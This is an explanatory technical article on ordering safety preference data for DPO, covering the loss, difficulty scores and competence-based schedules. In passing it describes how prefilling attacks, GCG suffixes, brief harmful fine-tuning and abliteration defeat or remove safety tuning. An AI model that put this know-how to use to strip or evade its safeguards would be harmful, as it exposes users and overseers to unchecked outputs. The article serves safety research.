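# Curriculum Learning for Safety Tuning with Direct Preference Optimisation

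## What is DPO safety tuning, and why might the order of the data matter?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model that already writes fluent text to favour some responses over others. To use it for safety tuning, a developer collects prompts that ask for something harmful, attaches a safe and an unsafe response to each, and trains the model to make the safe response more probable relative to the unsafe one. Training uses thousands of these pairs, normally in random order. Curriculum learning, an older idea, presents examples from easy to hard. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) combined the two in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* to test whether training on the easy pairs first makes a model safer.

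Each preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. For example, if the prompt asks for a senator's home address, the chosen response declines to give it, and the rejected response begins with "Sure" and offers to help. Kumar and colleagues found a nearly identical pair in a public dataset, but with the labels reversed, because "rejected" there meant less helpful, not less safe. DPO relies only on the labels to determine which response is better, so a model trained on the reversed pair learns to comply.

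### The loss and its gradient

Before DPO, developers mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a separate reward model on human comparisons, then pushed the language model towards high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is unnecessary. For any reward, the best model under that penalty has a known form, and one can turn the formula round to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

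$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. That leaves a loss that needs nothing but log-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

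- $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen (safe) response and $y^-$ the rejected (unsafe) one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy against which the loss measures change. In standard DPO it is the model as it stood before training, and it stays fixed.
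- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant, inherited from the drift penalty in RLHF. Kumar and colleagues set it to 0.1.

Write $g$ for the difference between the two log-ratios inside the loss. This log-ratio gap is zero when training has changed nothing, and it grows as the model moves towards the safe response relative to the unsafe one. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each training step, is then

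$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\beta g)\,\nabla_\theta g\right]$$

Here $\nabla_\theta g$ is the direction in which the gap grows fastest, so a step along it makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta g)$ is a weight on the pair, and it shrinks as the gap opens. At $\beta = 0.1$:

| Log-ratio gap $g$ | Weight $\sigma(-\beta g)$ |
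|---|---|
| −30 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

So, other things equal, a pair with a gap of 30 contributes a gradient about a tenth as large as it did at the start. Modest changes per token can produce a gap this large, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If each response has 100 tokens, the probability of each token has to change by roughly 15%, upwards in the safe response and downwards in the unsafe one.

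The gap that determines whether a pair is "already separated" measures only what has changed since the reference model. The model in training starts as a copy of that reference, so every pair begins at gap 0 and weight 0.5, even if the model already strongly preferred the safe response before training. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish easy pairs from hard ones at the start. As training proceeds, it gives less weight to pairs the model has learned to separate than to pairs that still lag. This is a kind of emphasis on hard cases, roughly the reverse of a curriculum. It also seems to be necessary, because the model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight.

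Order matters because a training step on one pair also shifts the gap on others, so a pair's contribution depends on what the model saw before it. If the early pairs teach something that carries over, the later ones start with the gap partly open and a weight below 0.5. Otherwise, they start with a weight of 0.5 and affect the model at full strength.

### Why DPO safety tuning is brittle

A jailbreak manipulates the input so that a model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. Quite simple jailbreaks often work on models that refuse plainly worded harmful requests. In an influential paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that this happens because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. They called this shallow safety alignment.

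Qi and colleagues started from the observation that refusals are formulaic. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then tested the base version of the same model, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions on its own, but only 2.1% when its responses were forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could therefore already continue a refusal, and safety training could get most of its effect just by teaching the model to begin with one. Consistent with this, a token-by-token comparison showed that the aligned and base models differed most at the start of the response and much less later on.

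This leaves the model open to prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. As the researchers supplied more of those words, the rate of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Further training also undid the safety tuning. Six steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the opening tokens.

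None of this is specific to DPO. These experiments used released chat models, and Qi and colleagues' explanation concerns supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training a model to imitate written responses) and RLHF. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give an argument that does cover DPO. Once a refusal is under way, the base model predicts its remaining tokens with high confidence, and a softmax output (the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities) barely responds to small parameter changes when one probability is close to 1. Later tokens therefore produce small gradients, and the learning happens in the first few tokens. However, their theorem assumes near-certainty, and the probabilities they discuss for real models are around 0.5, where the theorem's bound no longer constrains anything. I would rely more on the measured trend,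 a sharp rise in confidence after the first few tokens, than on the proof.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings and does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

A second criticism concerns the DPO loss itself. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed the gradient and found two faults for teaching refusal. First, once the safe response has gained a little more than the harmful one, the gradient's weight shrinks and DPO makes only very small updates, although a developer wants refusal to become close to certain and not merely more likely than before. Second, the loss depends on the size of the gap between the two responses, not on how it opens. If the log-probability of the safe response falls by 10 and that of the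 unsafe response falls by 40, the gap is 30 and the loss falls even though the safe response has become less likely.

The second fault is that the loss uses only two responses per prompt. It doesn't directly limit the probability of any other response, so a training step that makes the unsafe response less likely may make a third, equally bad response more likely. An attacker who can word a request in any way can look for wordings that produce those other responses.

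Experiments by Zhao and colleagues support part of this. Under prefilling attacks on Llama-3-8B, the DPO model gave harmful answers in 21.0% of cases, against 7.1% for SFT on examples in which a harmful opening turns into a refusal. They also found that DPO mainly affected the first few tokens, which is direct evidence that the earlier work lacked. But DPO did slightly better than SFT on the same model against GCG, which appends an optimised string of odd-looking text to the prompt (13.3% against 14.3%). It also did better in multi-turn conversations with the smaller Gemma-2-2B (44.6% against 50.5%). DPO therefore looks weak at recovering from a harmful opening, but not obviously worse than SFT elsewhere.

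The safe response itself can lose probability in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts with this family of methods and saw its refusal rate fall from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the drop to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model, and removing those pairs largely prevented it. The improvement came from changing which pairs were used, without reordering them.

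### Easy examples first

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) named the idea and defined it formally. A curriculum is a sequence of training distributions that starts with easy examples and ends with the full training set. Along the way, the variety of examples must increase and the weight on any example must never decrease, so easy examples stay in the pool once they are admitted. A schedule that later drops the easy examples does not meet this definition, although later authors also call it a curriculum.

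They proposed two reasons why it might work. First, the learner spends less time early in training on noisy or very hard examples that it cannot yet learn from. Second, training may end at a better solution. The loss surface of a neural network has many valleys, and gradient descent settles in one that depends on its route. Starting with easy examples resembles a known optimisation technique that first solves a smoothed version of a problem and then gradually restores the detail, in the hope of reaching a better valley.

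The experiments were small. In one, a network learned to classify rectangles, ellipses and triangles, and it did best when it spent the first half of the available training time on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Because that network had seen more examples, Bengio and colleagues also trained one on both sets mixed together, but it still did worse than the network trained with a curriculum. In another experiment, a language model that began with the 5,000 most frequent words and worked up to 20,000 finished with an average log-rank of 2.78 for the correct next word, against 2.83 without a curriculum (lower is better). The difference was statistically significant but not large. Ten years later, Hacohen and Weinshall reported faster learning and better final test performance on standard image datasets in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*.

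Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible, however, that some curricula are useless for some tasks. They noted that an example can be too easy to teach anything, and thought the most useful examples lie near the edge of what the learner can already do.

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training on safety data in easy-to-hard order teaches more robust features, so that refusal holds up on unfamiliar prompts and under attack. They count a pair as easy if the model's answer before training is already more similar to the safe response than to the unsafe one. Their method, Staged-Competence, orders the pairs this way, expands the pool of eligible pairs during training, and periodically replaces the reference model.

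The 2009 arguments concern faster training and better minima of the loss. They don't address whether a refusal survives past its first few tokens, which only experiments can show. One could also argue the opposite, that if the easiest pairs are those the model already handles safely, starting with them uses the early training steps on what the model least needs to learn.

### How to measure the outcome

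The *harmful response rate* is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully when nobody is attacking it. The *attack success rate* is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful response. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each response is harmful, so the judge's mistakes affect both rates.

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score of zero on the first two measures. Kumar and colleagues therefore also measure *over-refusal*, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. They use XSTest, a collection of such requests.

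*Out-of-distribution prompts* are test prompts from sources unlike the training data. They matter because a model can do well on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on by learning that dataset's common phrasing, and users will not keep to that phrasing.

A change in these rates can be stated in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. If a new training schedule reduces the share of harmful prompts that a model answers harmfully from 40% to 10%, the fall is 30 percentage points, or 75% in relative terms. A fall from 4% to 1% is also 75% in relative terms, but only 3 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues state their headline results in percentage points, averaged over three models with widely different starting rates, so the model with the most room to improve counts for most in the average.

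## How can one tell which preference pairs are hard?

A curriculum needs a difficulty score to rank preference pairs from easy to hard. Researchers have proposed several, based on different ideas of what makes a pair hard. The two responses may be almost equally good, a model may need a lot of training before it prefers the right one, or the prompt itself may be difficult. A pair can be easy in one of these senses and hard in another.

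Two properties matter for a curriculum: whether a score can compare pairs from different prompts, and whether it depends on the model in training.

| Score | A pair counts as easy if... | What the score needs | What it ranks | Depends on the model in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ranking (Curri-DPO) | it sets the best response to a prompt against the worst | Several ranked responses per prompt | Pairs within one prompt | No |
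| Rating or reward-model margin | a judge or reward model scores the two responses far apart | Two scores per pair | Whole dataset | No |
| Validation loss | a model trained on other pairs already favours the chosen response | Six extra DPO runs, each on half the data | Whole dataset | Yes |
| Implicit reward gap | an aligned model favours the chosen response more than its earlier version did | An aligned model and its earlier version | Whole dataset | Usually not |
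| Prompt complexity | sampled responses to the prompt are about equally predictable | Ten sampled responses and a second language model | Prompts across the dataset | Partly |
| Preference alignment margin | the untrained model's own response resembles the safe one | One sampled response and a sentence encoder | Whole dataset | Yes |

### Gaps between quality ratings

Curri-DPO, which Pattnaik and colleagues published in 2024, was an early curriculum for DPO. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, a judge (GPT-4 or a person) ranks four responses to each prompt. The best response paired with the worst makes an easy pair, the best with the third-best makes a medium one, and the best with the second-best makes a hard one.

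Curri-DPO ranks pairs only within a prompt. Suppose a judge rates the four responses to one prompt 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the four responses to another 10, 6, 3 and 1. The easy pair from the first prompt (9 and 6) has a gap of 3 points, while the hard pair from the second (10 and 6) has a gap of 4, so the "hard" pair is the clearer of the two. Curri-DPO therefore has no basis for sorting the pairs within a difficulty level, and it shuffles them. It also cannot be applied directly to a dataset with only one safe and one unsafe response per prompt.

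Using the size of the rating gap removes both restrictions. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) subtract the rejected response's rating from the chosen one's. Many preference datasets derive their labels from such ratings, so this score needs no extra annotation. However, it is coarse, because about half of the pairs in the two datasets they examined, UltraFeedback and Argilla, differ by less than one point.

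Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the absolute difference between the two responses' scores, which they call pairwise distinguishability. They take the scores either from GPT-4, on a scale of 1 to 10, or from the reward model ArmoRM.

These scores give the same order whichever model one trains, so they take little compute and can be reused. But a gap that is obvious to a judge may not be one that a particular model learns easily. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) divided pairs into three groups by how hard they were for a model, then compared the ArmoRM and GPT-4 margins across the groups. The margins overlapped so much that they were a poor guide to which pairs were hard for the model.

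Those pairs concerned general helpfulness. Safety data probably add another problem, because if every pair contrasts a clear refusal with a clearly harmful answer, a safety judge would give nearly all of them the same large gap, and the gap would do little to rank them by difficulty. This is an inference from the definition, not a measured result.

### How readily a model learns the pair

Gao and colleagues also measured difficulty more directly. A pair's *learned step* is the earliest training step after which $\beta g$ stays above 0.4, where $g$ is the log-ratio gap from the DPO loss. They computed it only on pairs held out of training, because for a training pair it would depend on when the model saw that pair. Across 40 training runs, using four models and ten samples of the training data for each model, the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order. This is good evidence that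 difficulty is a fairly stable property of a pair, at least for general preference data.

The learned step is expensive, since it requires checking every pair after every update. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced it with the *validation loss*. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO, and computed the DPO loss of each pair in the other half:

$$\text{VL}(x, y^+, y^-) = -\log \sigma(\beta g)$$

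They did this in both directions for three random splits, which gave six scoring models, and averaged the three losses for each pair. These averages correlated with the average learned step at 0.92 to 0.93 in each of the four models. Even this score, which needs less compute, takes as much training as three full DPO runs before the actual run begins.

If training on the other half has not affected a pair, $g$ is 0 and the validation loss is 0.69. If $\beta g$ has risen to 2, the loss is 0.13. If training on other pairs has moved the model towards the rejected response and $\beta g$ has fallen to −1, the loss is 1.31. So validation loss measures how much learning carries over from other pairs, which is the effect that makes order matter in DPO. An easy pair is one that the model mostly learns from the rest of the dataset.

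Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, avoid the extra training. They take a model that someone has already aligned, together with the version from before its alignment, and compute

$$\Delta r = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

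A pair counts as hard if its gap is small. The gap is the same quantity as $\beta g$, computed with a different model. Because the validation loss always falls as the gap rises, the two scores would order the pairs identically if the same model computed both. In practice, Gao and colleagues start from the model they intend to train and use the dataset they intend to order. Qi, Xu and Jin usually score with a different model, aligned on other data, so their result partly reflects someone else's earlier choice of preferences.

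Their theoretical argument is that a pair with a gap near zero has a larger gradient weight than one with a large positive gap, so a model can learn more from it. This is true of the scoring model, but every pair starts with the same weight in the model to be trained. The argument therefore holds only if pairs with small gaps in the scoring model are also slow to separate in the model to be trained.

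There is some evidence that the same pairs tend to be hard for different models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, pairs that were easy for a small model were usually easy for a larger one too. Qi, Xu and Jin selected hard pairs with three families of scoring models and got reward models of similar accuracy. They concluded that the rankings are similar, but this evidence is indirect, since different selections could also produce similar accuracy. The match is also imperfect, since Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did better with its own ranking than with one from a 3-billion-parameter model.

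The choice of model probably matters more for safety. Two models of the same size can differ completely in whether they refuse, but are unlikely to differ as much in whether they can follow a simple instruction.

### Difficulty of the prompt

Li and colleagues argue that the gap between two responses measures only part of a pair's difficulty. Both the weight and the direction of the DPO gradient can vary from pair to pair. They attribute variation in the weight mainly to responses of similar quality, and variation in the direction mainly to complex prompts, for which the model's probabilities are unreliable. Sorting pairs by the response gap would control only the variation in weight.

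They therefore add a score for *prompt complexity*. For each prompt, they sample ten responses and use a separate, fixed language model to compute the perplexity of each:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability that the fixed model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Prompt complexity is the standard deviation of the ten perplexities.

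The score seems to capture something people recognise as complexity. On 500 prompts, it had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the average rating of three annotators. Its ranking was also fairly stable when Li and colleagues changed the sampling temperature or the fixed model. The score was nearly unrelated to pairwise distinguishability, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.08 on two datasets.

The theory predicts that gradient variance falls as pairs become easier to distinguish, but the measurements, as labelled, show it rising by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 between pairs with low and high distinguishability. The labels may refer to difficulty ranks, which run the other way, in which case the measurements would agree with the theory.

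Prompt complexity probably wouldn't order harmful prompts by how safely the model responds to them. If the model always refuses a prompt in the same words, its ten responses will have similar perplexities. The same may be true if it always complies in much the same way, although it then has far more to learn. The spread could be largest for prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, which is useful to know. Prompt complexity also doesn't depend on the two responses in the pair, so all pairs with the same prompt get the same score.

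### The preference alignment margin

Kumar and colleagues wanted a score that compares pairs across the whole dataset and reflects how safely the model already behaves. They give each prompt to the untrained model and sample one response, $\hat{y}$. A sentence encoder, a small network that turns a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, then processes this response along with the safe and unsafe ones. The preference alignment margin is

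$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-})$$

where $e$ is the embedding of a response. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Training starts with the highest margins.

Pairs A and B are invented examples. In both, the safe response is a short refusal and the unsafe response complies. The prompt in pair A asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the untrained model declines. The prompt in pair B asks for an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords, and the untrained model writes one.

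| Pair | Untrained model's response | Cosine with safe response | Cosine with unsafe response | Margin | Place in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.47 | First |
| B | Complies | 0.30 | 0.74 | −0.44 | Second |

As intended, the model sees the pair it already handles safely before the one it gets wrong. Validation loss requires extra training, but the margin requires only one generated response per prompt and a little compute for encoding.

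The margin is a less direct measure of difficulty, though, because it depends on how closely a third response resembles the two given responses, while DPO changes the probabilities of those two. DPO can therefore be slow to separate a pair that has a high margin.

### Does the margin measure safety?

The first weakness is that the margin depends on a single response, which is partly random because Kumar and colleagues sampled it at temperature 0.7. Suppose the untrained model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, with a margin of 0.5 when it refuses and −0.4 when it complies. The average margin is −0.13, but a single sample would place the pair among the easiest 30% of the time and among the hardest 70% of the time. Averaging over several samples, as Li and colleagues do for prompt complexity, would reduce this noise. One sample is probably enough for prompts that the model nearly always refuses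 or nearly always answers.

A smaller concern is that the untrained model can write up to 512 tokens, but the encoder reads only the first 256. Kumar and colleagues expect this to have little effect because the content relevant to safety usually comes early. That is reasonable for a refusal, which is normally obvious from the first sentence, but less convincing for a response that opens with warnings and background and gives the harmful detail later.

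The choice of encoder is a bigger question. Kumar and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose model, and did not investigate whether a stronger one would order the pairs better. Developers train such encoders to place passages with similar meanings close together, and much of that similarity comes from topic and wording. An explanation of how to write a scam email shares much of its topic and wording with an explanation of why one shouldn't.

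Another test by Kumar and colleagues shows how much the embeddings contain about topic and phrasing. They trained a simple classifier on this encoder's embeddings to distinguish training prompts from those in three safety benchmarks. It scored between 0.96 and 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test didn't involve refusals, so it can't show that the encoder misses them. Even if the embeddings contain information about refusals, cosine similarity compares whole embeddings and can't pick out the relevant part as a trained classifier can.

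Subtracting one cosine from the other removes some of the influence of topic, but only if both responses discuss the topic to a similar extent. Often they don't, because a stock refusal barely mentions the subject while a harmful answer discusses it at length. Topic then helps identify hard pairs, because an untrained model that complies will also write about the subject and so resemble the unsafe response.

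The margin can mislead when the safe response also discusses the subject. Suppose the safe response in pair B explains how password scams work and how to report them. Its cosine with the untrained model's response might rise from 0.30 to 0.61, which would raise the margin from −0.44 to −0.13. The pair would look much easier, even though the model complied just as before. So the margin probably separates refusal from compliance fairly well when the safe responses are stock refusals, but much less well when they discuss the subject. This is an inference from how the score works. A direct test would have a judge label each of the untrained model's responses as a refusal or not, and compare those labels with the margins.

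The problem is more serious when the untrained model almost never refuses. Kumar and colleagues began their main experiments with abliterated models, which are released models whose refusal behaviour has been removed. Before training, these models gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of the prompts in the three safety benchmarks. The abliterated Llama model averaged 92%. If it did the same on the training prompts, it would have answered only about 8% of them safely. Those prompts could fill at most a quarter of the easiest third of the data, and the model would have complied with the rest of that third.

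For most pairs, the score would rank one compliant answer against another. A pair would come early because its safe response happened to discuss the subject, or because its unsafe response differed from the model's own in style or detail. The score might therefore partly sort the data by topic or by type of refusal. That order could still be useful, but it wouldn't run from prompts the model handles safely to prompts it doesn't.

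The estimate has two limitations. Training prompts may be milder than benchmark prompts, and Kumar and colleagues labelled about a tenth of them as not clearly harmful. The abliterated Yi model gave harmful answers to only about 74% of the benchmark prompts on average, so safe answers could make up most of its easiest third.

### Hard pairs and wrong labels

A pair can also look hard because its label is wrong. When difficulty is judged by the gap between ratings, measurement error makes wrong labels more common among the hard pairs. Suppose each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If one response is truly better by 3 points, the ratings will be in the wrong order about 2% of the time. If it is better by only half a point, that rises to about 36%. Many developers discard hard pairs for this reason, although Pang and colleagues argue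 that they still contain useful information if one trains on them with a different loss.

When difficulty is measured by validation loss, pairs are hard because they conflict with the rest of the data. In the pairs that Gao and colleagues found easiest, the chosen response was a plain answer and the rejected one was full of giggling and other childish interjections. In one of the hardest, the prompt asked for punctuation to be added to a short phrase. The rejected response did just that, while the chosen one went on to give a long description of a ferry route. In another, the chosen response was gushing chatter and the rejected one was a one-word answer. Most of the dataset trained the model to avoid responses like these chosen ones, so the pairs had a high loss.

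Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the labels were correct, but the tasks required long arithmetic or translation from Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues also reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, but performance still dropped when training reached them. They concluded that wrong labels are not the main cause of the drop.

However, the experiment is rather blunt. If a quarter of those pairs were mislabelled, reversing all of them would correct that quarter and spoil the rest. The result makes it unlikely that most hard pairs are mislabelled, but a substantial minority could be. More selective corrections, based on ArmoRM's scores, brought only small gains, which does support their conclusion.

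The form of the score determines whether errors count as hard or easy. Qi, Xu and Jin rank by the signed gap, so pairs in which the scoring model scores the rejected response higher count as the hardest. They call this "preference inversion" and regard it as undesirable, but their method selects these pairs first. Li and colleagues use the absolute difference, so such pairs can count as easy. If a judge gives the chosen response 3 and the rejected one 8, the pair has an easy gap of 5, although the scores contradict its label.

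Swapping a pair's labels changes the sign of its preference alignment margin. If the untrained model refuses, as in pair A, the margin goes from 0.47 to −0.47, and the mislabelled pair moves to the hard end. If the model complies, as in pair B, the margin goes from −0.44 to 0.44, and the pair moves to the easy end. For an abliterated model that complies with almost everything, mislabelled pairs would therefore tend to come first, where a curriculum is supposed to put the cleanest examples.

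Kumar and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only pairs in which a judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled one response safe and the other unsafe. Complete swaps should therefore be rare. A more likely error is a pair whose chosen response is also harmful. When they compared the judge with human labels on 200 responses from their models, 13 of its 14 mistakes were harmful responses labelled safe. If a similar mistake leaves a pair with a harmful chosen response, a compliant model's answer may resemble both responses about equally. The margin would then be close to zero, and the pair would count as fairly easy if most other margins are negative.

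## How do the schedules decide what the model sees, and when?

A difficulty score only ranks the pairs. A schedule then decides which of them can enter each training batch, how often each one comes back, and whether the reference model changes along the way. Kumar and colleagues compared five schedules using the same DPO loss and, for each model, the same pairs:

| Schedule | Stages | Pairs that can enter the next batch | Reference model |
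|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 1 | Any pair, in shuffled order | Fixed |
| Sequential | 1 | The next 32 pairs in easy-to-hard order | Fixed |
| Sqrt-Competence | 1 | A pool of the easiest pairs, which grows to the whole dataset | Fixed |
| Curri-DPO | 3 | Any pair in the current third of the data, in shuffled order | Replaced between stages |
| Staged-Competence | 3 | A pool of the easiest pairs in the current third, which grows to the whole third | Replaced between stages |

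All four curricula use the preference alignment margin as their difficulty score. The version of Curri-DPO in the table therefore uses the staging from Pattnaik and colleagues' method but not its judge rankings.

The Llama model has 7,371 training pairs. With 32 pairs in a batch, one epoch (a full pass through the data) takes about 230 steps, and five epochs take about 1,152. The staged schedules run five epochs on each third of the data, so they take the same total number of steps.

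### A fixed order

Sequential training sorts the pairs by margin and presents them in that order. As in standard DPO, each pair appears once per epoch, five times in all, and the reference model stays fixed. Only the order differs, so of the four curricula, this one best isolates the effect of order.

The curriculum is rather short, though. If the same order repeats in every epoch, as Kumar and colleagues' description suggests, the model reaches the hardest pairs after 230 steps, then returns to the easiest and spends the remaining four-fifths of training on pairs it has already seen. A similar doubt arose in machine translation after Kocmi and Bojar sorted one epoch of training data from easy to hard. In *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019) noted that the effect of this sorting on later epochs was unclear and that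 official evaluation results suggested it might hurt final performance.

Another drawback is that every batch contains pairs of nearly equal difficulty. The model gets no easy pairs while it trains on the hard ones, so it may partly forget what it learned from the easy ones. Bengio and colleagues' definition of a curriculum rules out such a schedule, because it requires easy examples to stay in the pool.

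### A pool that grows

Platanios and colleagues proposed a schedule that keeps the easiest examples available throughout training. At step $t$, each batch is drawn uniformly at random from the easiest share $c(t)$ of the data. They called $c(t)$ the model's competence. In their translation experiments, they counted long sentences and sentences with rare words as difficult.

The simplest version adds examples at a constant rate. But as the pool grows, each example in it has a smaller chance of entering the next batch, so the model has less opportunity to learn the later arrivals before still harder ones join them. Platanios and colleagues therefore made the pool grow at a rate inversely proportional to its size:

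$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{P}{c}$$

where $P$ is a constant. It follows that $c^2$ grows at a steady rate. If the pool starts at a share $c_0$ and reaches the whole dataset at step $T$, then

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

Platanios et al. and Kumar et al. both set $c_0$ to 0.01. With this value, about 32% of the data is available after a tenth of the $T$ steps, 50% after a quarter, 71% after half and 87% after three-quarters, so new examples are added more slowly as training goes on.

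With a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the square-root schedule did better than the constant-rate one on all three translation datasets. On the largest, English to German, it raised the BLEU score (which measures overlap with human translations) from 27.95 to 30.16 and reached the ordinary system's score in 55% of the training time. An older recurrent network barely improved on the same data, from 26.53 to 26.62. Platanios and colleagues attributed the difference to Transformers being harder to train. If so, there is little reason to expect a benefit in DPO, which starts from a finished language model, well past the unstable early phase of training.

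Despite its name, competence in this formula depends only on how far training has progressed. Even if the model learns nothing from the easiest pairs, half the data becomes available a quarter of the way through. *Dynamic Curriculum Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) argues that a preset curve may not suit every task, since a model with little training data improves slowly at first. It instead estimates competence from the model's performance on a development set (a small set of examples held out of training), but Kumar and colleagues kept the preset curve.

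### How often each pair appears

At each step, every pair in the pool has the same chance of selection. Over a whole run, easy pairs have a higher chance because they spend longer in the pool and make up almost all of it at the start.

Suppose the schedule covers $N$ pairs for $E$ epochs' worth of steps with batch size $b$, so that $T = EN/b$. At step $t$ the pool holds $c(t)N$ pairs, and each has a chance of $b/(c(t)N)$ of entering the batch. Let $d$ be a pair's difficulty rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair becomes available when $c(t)$ reaches $d$. Since $c_0$ is tiny, $c(t)$ is close to $\sqrt{t/T}$, so this happens at about step $d^2T$. Adding up the pair's chances from then to the end, with $s = t/T$, gives

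$$\text{expected appearances} \approx \int_{d^2T}^{T} \frac{b}{N\sqrt{t/T}}\,dt = E\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 2E(1-d)$$

For five epochs:

| Difficulty rank $d$ | Share of steps before the pair is available | Expected appearances | Chance that it never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 0% | 10 | Almost none |
| 0.25 | 6% | 7.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 2.5 | 8% |
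| 0.9 | 81% | 1 | 37% |
| 1 (hardest) | 100% | Almost 0 | Almost certain |

In standard DPO, the model would see every pair five times. Under competence-based sampling, the easier half of the data accounts for 75% of all draws and the hardest tenth for 1%. About a tenth of the pairs, roughly 740 of the Llama model's 7,371, are never drawn. The method therefore changes the composition of the training data as well as its order, so a gain over standard DPO could come from either.

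The calculation assumes that each batch is a fresh uniform draw from the pool. Platanios and colleagues specify this, but Kumar and colleagues say only, in their published algorithm, that the batch comes from the pool. A sampler that went through the whole pool before repeating any pair would reduce chance variation, but pairs admitted late would still have fewer batches in which to appear. A sampler would have to favour newly admitted pairs to even out how often each pair appears.

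The imbalance depends on the shape of the curve. If the pool grew at a constant rate from 1%, the easiest pairs would appear about 23 times and the median pair 3.5 times, so the square root is the milder choice. Platanios and colleagues also tried higher roots. For a $p$-th root, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{p}{p-1}\,E\left(1-d^{\,p-1}\right)$$

With a cube root, the easiest pair appears 7.5 times and the median pair 5.6 times. As $p$ increases further, nearly every pair approaches five appearances and the schedule becomes ordinary random training. This fits the reported finding that the square root worked best and the benefit faded as $p$ increased.

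The two methods also differ in how long the curriculum lasts. Platanios and colleagues set $T$, the end of a first phase, to roughly the time an ordinary run needed to reach 90% of its final score, then continued training on the full dataset. Kumar and colleagues set $T$ to the end of training, or of the stage in a staged schedule, which nearly removes the hardest pairs. If the pool instead reached full size halfway through a five-epoch run, the easiest pair would appear about 7.5 times and the hardest about 2.5 times.

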